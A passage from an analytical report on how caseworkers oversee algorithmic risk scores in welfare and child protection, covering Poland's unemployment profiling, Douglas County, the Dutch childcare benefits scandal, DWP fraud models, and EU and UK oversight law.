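| Longest action plan | 180 days | 540 days | 720 days |
| Internship referrals, as a share of help given | 2.1% | 9.9% | 0.8% |

Job centres could offer people in the third profile only two optional schemes, which they seldom ran, and outsourced services, which were scarce. Nobody could appeal against a profile. One unemployed person whom researchers interviewed did not know which profile the counsellor had assigned, or even what the profiles were.

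### Why counsellors hardly ever changed a profile

Early figures showed that counsellors overrode the computer in 0.58 percent of cases, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3 percent of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people per counsellor on average, and if each counsellor had profiled that many, 0.58 percent would come to between one and two changes each. About half the counsellors therefore knew how to change a profile and had seen a reason to at least once, but very few did so often.

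A low override rate does not prove overreliance, because the profiles might have been right. In this case, though, it is unlikely that more than 99 percent of them were right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable and that the developers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analyses. These findings do not show how many profiles were wrong.

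Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on overreliance has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. Her mixed-methods study of the Polish system identifies four groups of factors that shape how well frontline staff can oversee an algorithm: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The earlier studies of the same system contain examples of each.

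The policy was ambiguous because the labour ministry presented the algorithm as advice but also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions. The ministry's handbook said counsellors could change a profile if a client's attitude did not seem to match their answers. This described overriding the algorithm as a defence against dishonest clients, and gave less encouragement to counsellors who believed the client and doubted the algorithm.

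Counsellors had to do more work to disagree with the technology than to agree with it. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification, and saw a reminder in green that the system recorded every change. The ministry could inspect these records. Extra work also discouraged rejections in the greenhouse gas experiment, but nobody there had to worry about an inspection.

Counsellors had little time for profiling interviews. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions. One short-staffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider results in detail, and also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

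Managers had their own incentives. Job centres that got more people into work received extra money, which they could share out as bonuses. Flaszyńska writes that poorly paid staff often saw these bonuses as an additional month's salary. One manager told researchers about urging staff to "pick raisins", meaning to invest in the most motivated clients. An office run this way gains little when a counsellor moves a hard-to-place person out of the third profile.

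Counsellors had different ideas of their job. In many areas the computer's result was in effect the decision. Elsewhere counsellors treated it as one part of a broader diagnosis, or adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. One counsellor had little reason to question the third profile, because it spared her work. She was pleased that she did not have to "take care of" the people in it, because she believed many of them did not want a job or could not take one, and she preferred to spend the time on people she could help.

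### How much of this was cognitive?

Misplaced trust in the computer does not explain the low override rate well. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 job centres, 44.6 percent said that profiling did not help them direct support better, and 80.1 percent wanted the rules changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, likewise found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. But the survey recorded the views of offices, and a counsellor who dislikes a system in general can still fail to question its result in a particular interview.

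A counsellor who accepts a doubtful profile to avoid trouble with a supervisor has judged the risk to themselves sensibly and has not misperceived anything, even though the unemployed person loses support. The Swiss caseworkers in Fribourg may have judged their own risk in the same way.

Time pressure is a less clear case. A counsellor who has five minutes and never looks for contrary evidence fits the definition of automation bias. But the cause is the queue of people waiting, and the same counsellor might check carefully if given half an hour.

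The override rate also leaves out everything counsellors did before the computer produced a profile. They entered most of the answers themselves, and the ministry advised them to hide the questionnaire from the unemployed person. One question, about what made it difficult to take up work, offered 22 answers, none of which was homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless client, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if she thought it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that homeless people ended up in the third profile whatever the automated score.

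Conditional answers left just as much room for judgment. A person might agree to commute three hours a day if the pay were high enough, and the counsellor had to decide on the spot whether that counted as readiness. A counsellor who picks answers with a certain profile in mind doesn't need to override the result. The ministry would count that case as the counsellor agreeing with the computer, even though the counsellor had picked the answers to produce that result.

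Some counsellors also skipped questions when they thought they already knew the answer. They might conclude from past refusals of job offers that someone lacked motivation, although the person could have refused for other reasons and their situation could have changed since. The counsellor's guess then fills a gap in the system's input, and the result can seem to confirm it, as with the caseworkers' remarks in Rotterdam's fraud model.

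The interviews don't show how often caseworkers left a profile unchanged because they agreed with it, and how often because of workarounds, fear or unthinking deference. Fear and workload probably discouraged overrides more than trust in the algorithm did, since staff complained about the system and the software made every change visible. The ministry could have tested this by removing the justification and the warning in randomly chosen job centres. If overrides there had risen from 0.6 to 5 percent, the difference would have measured the effect of paperwork and surveillance. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against parts of the profiling system in June 2018, and the government later abolished profiling before anyone had run such a test.

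### Earlier interviews about judgement and algorithms

Older interview studies also found that officials rarely just deferred to algorithmic tools. In *From Satisficing to Artificing*, Snow (2021) asked frontline officials how they used such tools. Most often they combined the tool with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing". They ignored the tool less often and rarely deferred to it.

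These officials are describing their own work, and their agencies have usually asked them to combine the tool with their own judgement. A Polish counsellor who considered each profile for ten seconds before accepting it could sincerely have said they did this. The answer becomes informative when an official can also say what would lead them to set the tool aside.

Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed child welfare workers in Allegheny County, where records showed that staff often departed from their screening tool's scores. Workers relied on what they knew about a family beyond the tool's data and on their beliefs about what the tool could do better or worse than they could. They also responded to pressure from the organisation. And they saw that the tool forecast outcomes such as a child's removal from home, while they had to judge whether a report called for an investigation.

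An outsider could easily mistake that last reason, which reflects a difference in aims, for algorithm aversion. At the time of the interviews, such tools were mostly statistical models of past records. Workers' reasons may be different for a language model that can also read the report.

### What child welfare teams said about scores

Recordings can capture reasoning that people would forget or tidy up in an interview. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. The teams decided which reports to investigate, and a supervisor could review the decision. Their task was closer to choosing which benefit claims to check than to refusing a claim.

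In a randomised trial, some of the teams could see a score from 1 to 20, much like the one Grimon and Mills studied, for a child's risk of removal from home. They first discussed the family's history and the new report, and were supposed to look at the score only after reaching an initial view. Each case took about 12 minutes, including the decision. The score was based on 460 pieces of information about the past and did not take the new report into account.

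When the score matched their own view, workers said it made sense and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which a worker questioned such a score.

Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found those in the middle useless. One team that was unsure whether to investigate took a score of 8 as a reflection of its own uncertainty. A worker on another case called a 12 "a very neutral number". But the screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, which was below 5 percent for every score under 9 and 35 percent for a 20. An 8 therefore meant a low risk of removal, not an even chance. As in Grimon and Mills's trial, workers ignored the percentages, and they seem to have assumed that a score near the middle of the scale meant the outcome was uncertain. This error in perceiving an output is among the clearest examples of human-cognitive bias in the transcripts.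 It may have done little harm, since a low risk of removal does not settle whether a particular allegation needs investigating.

Disagreement led to the longest discussions. Workers then explained why the score was wrong instead of reconsidering the case, and they mostly pointed to what the algorithm could not know:

- A team decided against investigating a child with a score of 19 because the concerns about the parents' drug use were old and the agency had already looked into them.
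- Another team thought a score was too high because of alcohol, when the report noted that the parents had been sober for two weeks.
- In a third case, workers suspected that the score reflected allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight, while the new report concerned a step-parent.
- A worker dismissed another 19, in a case of suspected neglect, on the grounds that the boy was not malnourished, had some soap to wash with and had got home from school.

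Some of these objections were sound. The algorithm had no access to the new report, as the agency had taught the workers in a three-hour course. Other explanations were guesses. One worker thought a score was low because the family's only history was a drink-driving charge, but the algorithm did not use parents' criminal records. The team had those records and assumed the algorithm used them too.

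This is direct evidence that people supply their own reason for a score that comes without an explanation. In the hypothetical example of the electricity bill, a high score made an innocent document look suspicious. In Douglas County, workers more often invented a reason to discount the score. They even speculated about scores for reports that arrived after 5 p.m., which the system did not score. A benefit caseworker who wrongly believes that a fraud score includes criminal convictions could make either mistake, giving a high score too much weight or dismissing it because the convictions are old.

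### Two changed decisions

In only two cases did a high score change what a team did. In one, the team had decided not to investigate cuts that might have come from scratching, but after it saw a score of 16, a worker argued that nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, the team saw no need for a new case because the child already had an open one, but a score of 20 made a worker uncomfortable enough to alert the colleagues handling the open case to new allegations of sexual abuse. Both changes increased scrutiny. If benefit caseworkers responded in the same one-way manner, high scores would lead to extra checks, but low scores would not clear anyone of suspicion.

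Two changes is a small number, although only some of the 207 reports came with a score. It does not show underreliance on the score either, because nobody knows which of the original decisions were wrong.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no significant association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72), and take this to confirm that scores rarely led teams to reconsider. This is weak evidence because the margin of error is wide. The odds of an investigation could have been about three times as high for a score of 20 as for a score of 1, or far lower. More importantly, even a clear association would not have shown that scores influenced decisions, since a long family history can raise the score and independently worry the workers. In the larger trial, which compared teams with and without scores, access appeared to make teams slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

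The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool. Workers knew researchers were watching and may have argued more carefully than usual, though they also chatted freely about their private lives. Teams that must reach a consensus before they see a score may also defer to it less than a caseworker who decides alone with a flag already on the screen.

### Why stated reasons may not be causes

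The Douglas County workers made their first decision before they saw the algorithm's score, so their criticisms of the algorithm cannot explain that decision. The criticisms could at most explain why they stuck to it, and even that is doubtful. The algorithm never took the new report into account, but workers objected to this only when the score disagreed with their decision. If this omission had been their real reason for discounting scores, they should also have drawn less reassurance from scores that matched. Motivated reasoning fits the pattern better, although a more innocent explanation is that a team has no practical need to discuss the flaws of a score that would not change its decision.

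People in interviews are also explaining themselves to a stranger. A Polish counsellor who blames the workload may be right, but that is also easier to say than admitting to not having thought about the profile. Someone who feared a supervisor might prefer to say that the computer was usually correct. People also can't report an influence they never noticed, which was a problem in the Home Office's interviews about summaries too.

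Interviews and transcripts are still the best available evidence for some questions. Override statistics could not have revealed that counsellors recorded homelessness as "too much competition", or that child welfare workers misunderstood which records a score used. An agency can correct both problems by changing a form or a training course, without first proving that either altered a decision. To find out whether a stated reason caused a decision, the agency would have to attach random scores to identical reports and see whether teams called the family's history irrelevant only when the score was inconvenient.

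## Fraud flags in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

The child welfare teams in Douglas County were supposed to form a first view of a report before they looked at the score. Fraud reviewers usually see the flag first, because a claim only reaches them once something has marked it as suspect. They look for what is wrong with the claim, while a caseworker handling a new claim asks whether the family qualifies.

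A flag also affects when a caseworker stops checking a claim. The caseworker can stop on an ordinary claim once the required documents agree, but a reviewer who has found nothing wrong with a flagged claim may suspect that the problem is still hidden and keep looking. Suppose each detail in an honest claimant's file has a 3 percent chance of containing a harmless discrepancy, such as a misspelt street name. A caseworker who checks 10 details has a 26 percent chance of finding at least one discrepancy, and a reviewer who checks 40 has a 70 percent chance.

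Agencies flag risky claims to make staff examine them more closely, so the longer search is not in itself a bias. The reviewer errs by treating a discrepancy as confirmation of the flag, since such a search would find one in most honest files too. The amount of harm depends on what the rules allow a reviewer to do about a small discrepancy, and the Dutch rules allowed a great deal.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

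The scandal that may have influenced Dutch civil servants' survey answers involved a childcare benefit for parents who work or study. The benefit covers a third of childcare costs for high-income families and up to 96 percent for low-income families. The tax authorities pay it in advance and calculate the final amount later.

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began to score applications with a "risk classification model". Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked, drawing mainly on a 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority. Developers built the model by comparing past applications that the authorities had classed as correct or incorrect. It gave each new application points for several dozen risk factors and added them up. The tax authorities approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to officials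 for manual review. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it got higher scores.

The officials who reviewed these applications could decide that a parent was a fraudster however small the mistake, and the tax authorities could then demand tens of thousands of euros. But nobody told the officials why an application had a high score. They knew only that it resembled applications the authorities had once classed as incorrect, and the resemblance might have been in the paperwork or in the parent's nationality. Selection by the model also immediately suspended a parent's payments, before any official had judged the case.

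The Dutch tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims.

### The model, the recovery rules and the reviewers

The evidence about the model is fairly strong. The Data Protection Authority established that citizenship was one of its inputs. The Dutch government replied to Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, because a model whose scores depend partly on whether someone is Dutch ranks people partly by nationality, even if it treats all foreigners alike. Amnesty International calls this use of citizenship racial profiling.

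The number of families who came under review only because of the citizenship factor depends on how many points it was worth. The model was also not the only cause of the scandal. The government had been tightening enforcement since 2011, two years before the model existed, and Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to the model.

The recovery rules themselves did a lot of damage, independently of any algorithm. If a childcare contract lacked a signature, or a parent paid their own share of the costs late, the tax authorities could reclaim all the benefits they had paid and stop future payments. Suppose two families each have childcare costs of €15,000 a year, and both forget a signature. The high-income family has received about €5,000 and has to repay it. The lowest-income family has received €14,400, so it has to repay almost three times as much for the same mistake.

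Another rule applied to parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters. If they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authorities automatically recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" as well, and refused to let them repay in instalments. Both families in the example would have lost that option. Nobody checked what the parents had intended, so caseworkers' judgement, and any bias in it, played no part in this step. Amnesty International takes these details from a parliamentary committee, which concluded in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented.

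The reviewers' employer also had a reason to find fraud, because the tax authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their new detection methods. An official who upheld a doubtful accusation may have been trying to meet that target, or applying a harsh rule as written, without misjudging the evidence.

The clearest evidence of bias among officials comes from searches they made outside the model. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Officials also called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". These facts support Amnesty International's conclusion that the tax authorities assumed a link between fraud and ethnic background. But officials showed this prejudice without being prompted by a score from the model, so it is not evidence that they deferred to one.

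These facts also do not show whether reviewers upheld flags despite evidence in a parent's favour, which would be a sign of automation bias. Gap-filling seems likely, since officials had an unexplained score and stereotypes that could seem to explain it, but how often it happened is unknown. Removing citizenship from the model would have sent fewer foreign parents to review, but a parent who was still reviewed and had an unsigned contract would have faced the same demand for repayment.

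### Referrals without a score in the United Kingdom

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not show the output of its fraud model to the employees who decide whether to pay benefit advances. New claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for an advance if they cannot wait for their first payment, and they repay it later. Since 2021, the machine-learning model has estimated the probability that each request is fraudulent. An employee reviews the riskiest requests and decides whether to pay.

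These employees refuse money to people who may urgently need it, so their decisions are closer to benefit decisions than most of those studied in job centres and child welfare. But the employees decide only on the advance. Someone they turn down can ask again, and the department decides separately whether that person is entitled to Universal Credit.

According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department's public record of the tool from December 2025, staff receive a mix of high-risk requests and requests from a control group. The control group includes randomly chosen requests that the model rated as low risk. Referrals contain no risk rating, and staff do not learn that a model produced them. The department uses the control group both to find fraud the model has missed and to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already suspects.

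When the score is hidden, employees can't misread it, anchor on it or invent a reason for it. The Colorado teams misread a rating of 8 out of 20 as an even chance. Employees also can't trust the model more when it flags a foreigner than when it flags a Briton, because they see no advice to follow selectively.

But the referral itself is still a flag, because most requests never reach an employee and claimants usually receive the money the same day. Anyone who works on referrals can therefore guess that something about these requests looked wrong. The control group weakens that inference only if it is large enough and staff know about it. A sensible employee would start with an open mind if half of all referrals were controls, but if only one in fifty were, a referral would mean almost the same as a fraud flag. The department has withheld the scale of the tool's use, saying that disclosure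 could help criminals.

Blinding also does not counter stereotypes that staff already hold, because they still see the claimant's details. The model may even strengthen these stereotypes. It refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, so non-UK nationals make up a larger share of the cases staff review than of all applicants. Staff who notice this may conclude that foreigners cheat more, although the model selected those cases.

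Staff also cannot catch some of the model's mistakes. If they knew that a claimant's age had raised the score, for example, they could ignore that reason. The public record lists "N/A" for required training, which makes sense for a tool that staff are not supposed to notice. But staff still need to know what a referral means, including that some of the requests they review reached them by chance.

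### What the fairness figures show

DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers advance requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model referred people in different groups and how often staff then refused the advance. It gives ratios but not the underlying rates. A referral ratio of 2 means the model referred a group twice as often as the comparison group.

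| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Refused by staff after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
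| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The 0.97 for non-UK nationals is the only figure in the table that is not statistically significantly different from 1. The striking figure for people aged 66 and over means little, because they make up only 0.1 percent of the data and can claim Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances.

To illustrate the nationality figures, suppose the model refers 1 percent of UK nationals and staff refuse 20 percent of those referred (both rates are invented). Out of 100,000 UK nationals, staff would review 1,000, refuse 200 and pay 800. Out of 100,000 non-UK nationals, they would review 2,270, refuse about 440 and pay about 1,830. More than twice as many non-UK nationals would go through an extra check and still be paid. The check is usually short, and the median delay for people whom the model flagged and staff approved was one day.

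The table can't show whether staff were biased, because DWP counts a referral as correct if an employee refused the advance. The employees' decisions are therefore checked only against themselves. Suppose staff refuse 20 of every 100 referred requests from each nationality group. The published ratio would be the same whether 20 in each group were fraudulent and staff made no mistakes, or only 10 of the non-UK nationals' requests were fraudulent and staff also refused 10 honest ones because they distrusted foreigners.

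The figures make one kind of bias less likely, in which staff simply treat a referral as a decision to refuse. Staff with that bias would refuse most people in every group, and the ratios in the last column would be close to 1. Instead, staff refused referred couples about a quarter as often as referred single people, and claimants aged 55 to 65 a little over half as often as those aged 35 to 44. Something other than the referral influenced them. It could be evidence in the file, which would mean that they corrected for the model referring too many older people, or a belief that older people are honest.

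Staff cleared older claimants more often, but they did not clear non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals. Either the model's flags were about as accurate for both nationality groups, or the model wrongly flagged non-UK nationals more often and staff did not correct it.

DWP calls the result for a group "good" if the two ratios are both above 1 or both below 1. The figures for couples show that this is a weak test. The model referred couples only slightly less often than single claimants, but staff refused referred couples far less often. If staff refused 20 percent of referred single claimants, they refused about 5 percent of referred couples and cleared the rest. The assessment still counts this as a sign that the model works effectively, because both ratios are below 1. The assessment also found problems with nationality and the older age groups, and the department promised to retrain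 the model.

### A clue in the control group

The control group could show whether a referral alone makes staff suspicious. DWP reports that staff confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among high-risk requests as in a random comparison sample. According to the annex, this sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". The department probably took the same fraction of each category or weighted the results, so that the sample represents all requests. If half the sample were high-risk and the results were unweighted, its fraud rate would be at least half that of high-risk requests, and the multiple could not be much above 2.

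In that case, staff refuse a surprising number of ordinary requests. If they refused 14.5 percent of high-risk requests, for example, they would also refuse 5 percent of the comparison sample, nearly all of which the model rates as low risk. Perhaps 5 percent of all requests are fraudulent, or perhaps staff assume that any request they are given to review must have something wrong with it, and refuse honest people whom the department selected at random.

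The official estimates are too imprecise to show which is true. The department estimates that fraud and error on advances in 2024–25 came to between £0 and £60 million, or 0 to 7.5 percent of the £0.8 billion paid. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, acknowledges in a letter to MPs, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud on advances and infers the level from wider statistics.

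The department could find out by having experienced investigators re-examine the control requests that staff refused. If most turned out to be honest, that would be direct evidence of a bias that hiding the score had failed to remove. Even publishing the refusal rate would help, since a rate far above 7.5 percent would be hard to explain by fraud alone.

### Objections and the department's reply

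Before the department published its fairness assessment, Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* argued that the system discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. The later figures are consistent with part of this argument, since the model referred older people and non-UK nationals more often without staff finding proportionally more fraud among them. They do not support the claim about disabled people, at least in 2024–25, because the model referred people who reported an illness much less often than others, though illness is only a rough guide to disability.

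The department's public statements have also changed. In early 2024 a minister said, in an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament, that checks for bias had not identified "any areas of concern". The Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, later found that the department had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning. The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs* reported that the department defended its methods. The department's own assessment then showed that the model was not working as well as expected for some groups.

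Critics also question whether the model is worth using. Schofield reports that staff refused around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, which saved less than £5 million. That is about 2,300 refusals a year, while the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, that the figures cast doubt on whether the tool is proportionate. Other controls account for most of the fall in fraud. The low number of refusals also limits the harm from wrongful ones, although losing an advance is serious for someone with no money for food.

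Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. Age is the only legally protected characteristic in the assessment, because too few high-risk claimants answered the department's optional equality questions. With better data, the department could check the model for differences by ethnicity or sex. It could test its staff without those answers, by using mock files that differ only in the claimant's name.

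A spokesperson told Trendall that "real people always make the final call". This matters because a person can listen to an explanation and approve a request the model rates as risky, and the refusal ratios suggest that staff often do. But it doesn't fully answer the critics, because the model selects who faces an extra check before any person is involved. Staff also cannot allow for the model referring foreigners more than twice as often if they do not know that it does. Finally, the assurance depends on the human decision being sound, which the department has not shown.

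### Choosing Universal Credit claims to review

The department is now testing a model on existing awards. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that the model identifies claims for Targeted Case Reviews. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether people are getting the correct amount, and may find overpayments, underpayments or possible fraud. The reviews are therefore closer to an award or refusal of benefit than decisions on advances are.

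Software already helped to choose these claims. In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2024), a minister said the department used "advanced analytics" to find patterns that could suggest fraud or error, and passed such claims to teams that included Targeted Case Review agents. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, by the Child Poverty Action Group, describes the use of automation and data matching, and cites the department's estimate that about 30 percent of reviews would find an incorrect claim.

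In October 2026, the month before the news of the test, an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, what proportion the department upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The reply in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gave none of these figures, but stated that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This is compatible with the test, because the model selects claims for a review and any fraud investigation would come later, though the difference may not be obvious to a claimant whom the model has selected.

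The department again says that staff will make all the decisions. But it would be harder to keep these reviewers neutral than the staff who handle advances, because they can tell from the name "Targeted Case Review" that someone had a reason to pick the claim. If 30 percent of selected claims are incorrect, reviewers should find nothing wrong with most of them. If a better model raised that share to 60 percent, fewer honest people would face a review, but their reviewers would have more reason to expect an error and less practice at finding none. Adding randomly chosen claims would help, provided that reviewers knew about them.

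### Inquiries and disclosures as evidence about judgement

The Dutch inquiries began with families whom the state had wronged. Starting there makes sense for finding injustice, but those families are a poor sample for measuring reviewers' errors, because the sample leaves out the flagged families whom reviewers cleared. If reviewers upheld 1,000 false flags, their error rate on false flags would be about 83% if they cleared 200 others, but about 5% if they cleared 20,000.

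Inquiries also examine who was responsible and whether the authorities broke the law. The official's reason may matter little for those purposes, because the parent suffered the same wrong whether the official trusted the score, disliked foreigners or followed a harsh instruction. An agency that wants to prevent a repetition has to know which reason applied, because better explanations of the score would help only if the official had trusted it.

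*Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of Targeted Case Review, reports interviews with 22 people who had been through a review. Evidence from claimants has a different gap, because they can describe what the department asked for and how it treated them but cannot know what a reviewer believed before opening the file.

Agencies choose what to include in official disclosures. Trendall found that the department had removed details from 17 fields in the public record of the advances model. Keeping the model's inputs secret is reasonable, because fraudsters could use them to avoid detection. It is harder to see how anyone could exploit the share of control-group requests that staff refuse. The department planned to publish a further assessment of the retrained model during 2026. Comparing the new ratios with the old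 ones would show whether the model had improved, but learning anything about the staff who review requests would require the refusal rates and a second review of the refused requests.

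## Legal duties of human oversight and tested safeguards

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) says that a person always makes the final decision. This matters legally because, under British and European data protection law, some of a claimant's rights depend on whether a person really took part in the decision. The European Union's AI Act will also require agencies to assign people who can overrule the software. None of these laws specifies how many errors those people must catch.

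### The AI Act names automation bias

The AI Act treats software as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits (Statewatch, *Annex I*). This is because claimants typically depend on the benefits and are in a vulnerable position in relation to the authority (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 58*).

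Article 14 of the Act requires the provider, usually the company that developed the software, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable these people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any situation, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article mentions no other cognitive bias, although the requirement on interpretation could cover a caseworker who reads a score of 8 out of 20 as an even chance.

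These duties do not yet apply to benefit software. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026) notes, but an amending regulation that the EU published on 24 July postponed them to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Under the Act, a provider who follows a published standard is presumed to comply with the matching duty, so the standard on oversight will largely determine what providers have to do about automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* recommends that future standards refer to the latest research on how people use AI.

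The AI Act places the explicit duty concerning automation bias on providers, but agencies control many of the causes, such as workload, training and what happens to staff who make mistakes. A better screen would have done little for Polish counsellors who had five minutes per interview. Article 26 requires agencies to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that agencies should share the duty. It also argues that a warning alone should not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. Proving a breach would be hard, since a single bad decision rarely demonstrates bias. A court would probably rely on experts to review the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions.

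The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of which benefit tools are high-risk. A fraud flag is high-risk even though a case handler then assesses the claim, because the flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal. A chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular claim is also high-risk. Software that summarises medical reports is exempt if the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But the exemption depends on this review, which automation bias weakens. If a busy case handler starts to read only the summaries, the tool becomes decisive even though the software hasn't changed.

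### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to benefit decisions. Its Article 22 prohibits wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. A benefit agency is most likely to rely on the exception for decisions allowed by law.

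A caseworker's signature may not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22. In a case about credit scoring, the German credit agency SCHUFA argued that a bank had made the decision when it refused a loan to a woman known as OQ because of her SCHUFA score. The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (*Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*). Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the German court's description of the facts, which said that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

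The ruling concerned two separate companies, whereas a benefit agency often produces both the score and the decision. The same reasoning could still count against an agency whose caseworkers refuse nearly every claim with a high risk score.

However, those caseworkers might have refused most of the same claims without seeing the score. An agency could test this by hiding the score in a random sample of cases. Telling staff to override the score more often would improve the agency's legal position, but it would help claimants only if staff overrode the score in the right cases.

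The EU is revising the GDPR. Member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the other EU institutions were still to come, so Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling remain in force for now.

The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision resulted from profiling. The Act gives organisations more freedom to automate decisions, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records, but they must tell people about significant automated decisions,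 let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. A claimant whose caseworker merely confirmed the software's result could therefore argue that these rights apply.

Older British law also limits rubber-stamping. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, explains that the Social Security Act 1998 lets computers make benefit decisions but presumes that a human is responsible for the computers. Too little human oversight may be an unlawful "fettering of discretion", where officials fail to use the judgement the law requires. Claimants are entitled to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal, and a caseworker who followed an unexplained score will find it difficult to write one.

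### Advisory guidance in the United States

The main US federal guidance on AI in benefits is advisory. In April 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which funds programmes such as Medicaid, published a plan for state and local agencies. HHS (2024) describes automation bias as processes or practices that deter staff from thinking critically about an output. Its examples are penalties for questioning the system and a pace of work that rules out meaningful review. Managers can change these conditions, whereas the AI Act describes automation bias as a tendency in the person.

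HHS's highest risk tier includes tools that recommend eligibility decisions, even if a caseworker reviews each recommendation. Chatbots that answer staff questions are generally in the middle tier, but they move to the lowest if the agency requires staff to check each answer against the policy manual. Summaries of case files are also in the lowest tier. Like the EU's exemption, the lowest tier relies on checks that staff may skip.

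The plan's recommendations were never mandatory, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. SNAP has a firmer limit, because the Food and Nutrition Act requires states to use staff employed under merit-system rules to certify that households are eligible. The Act doesn't limit how much those staff may rely on software, so a caseworker who accepts every AI flag could still comply with it.

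### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies algorithms in government, argues that such rules give a false sense of security. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the policies expect people to recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests people cannot do this reliably. Second, the promise of a human check makes faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable. Vendors and agencies can then avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause, because a person made the decision.

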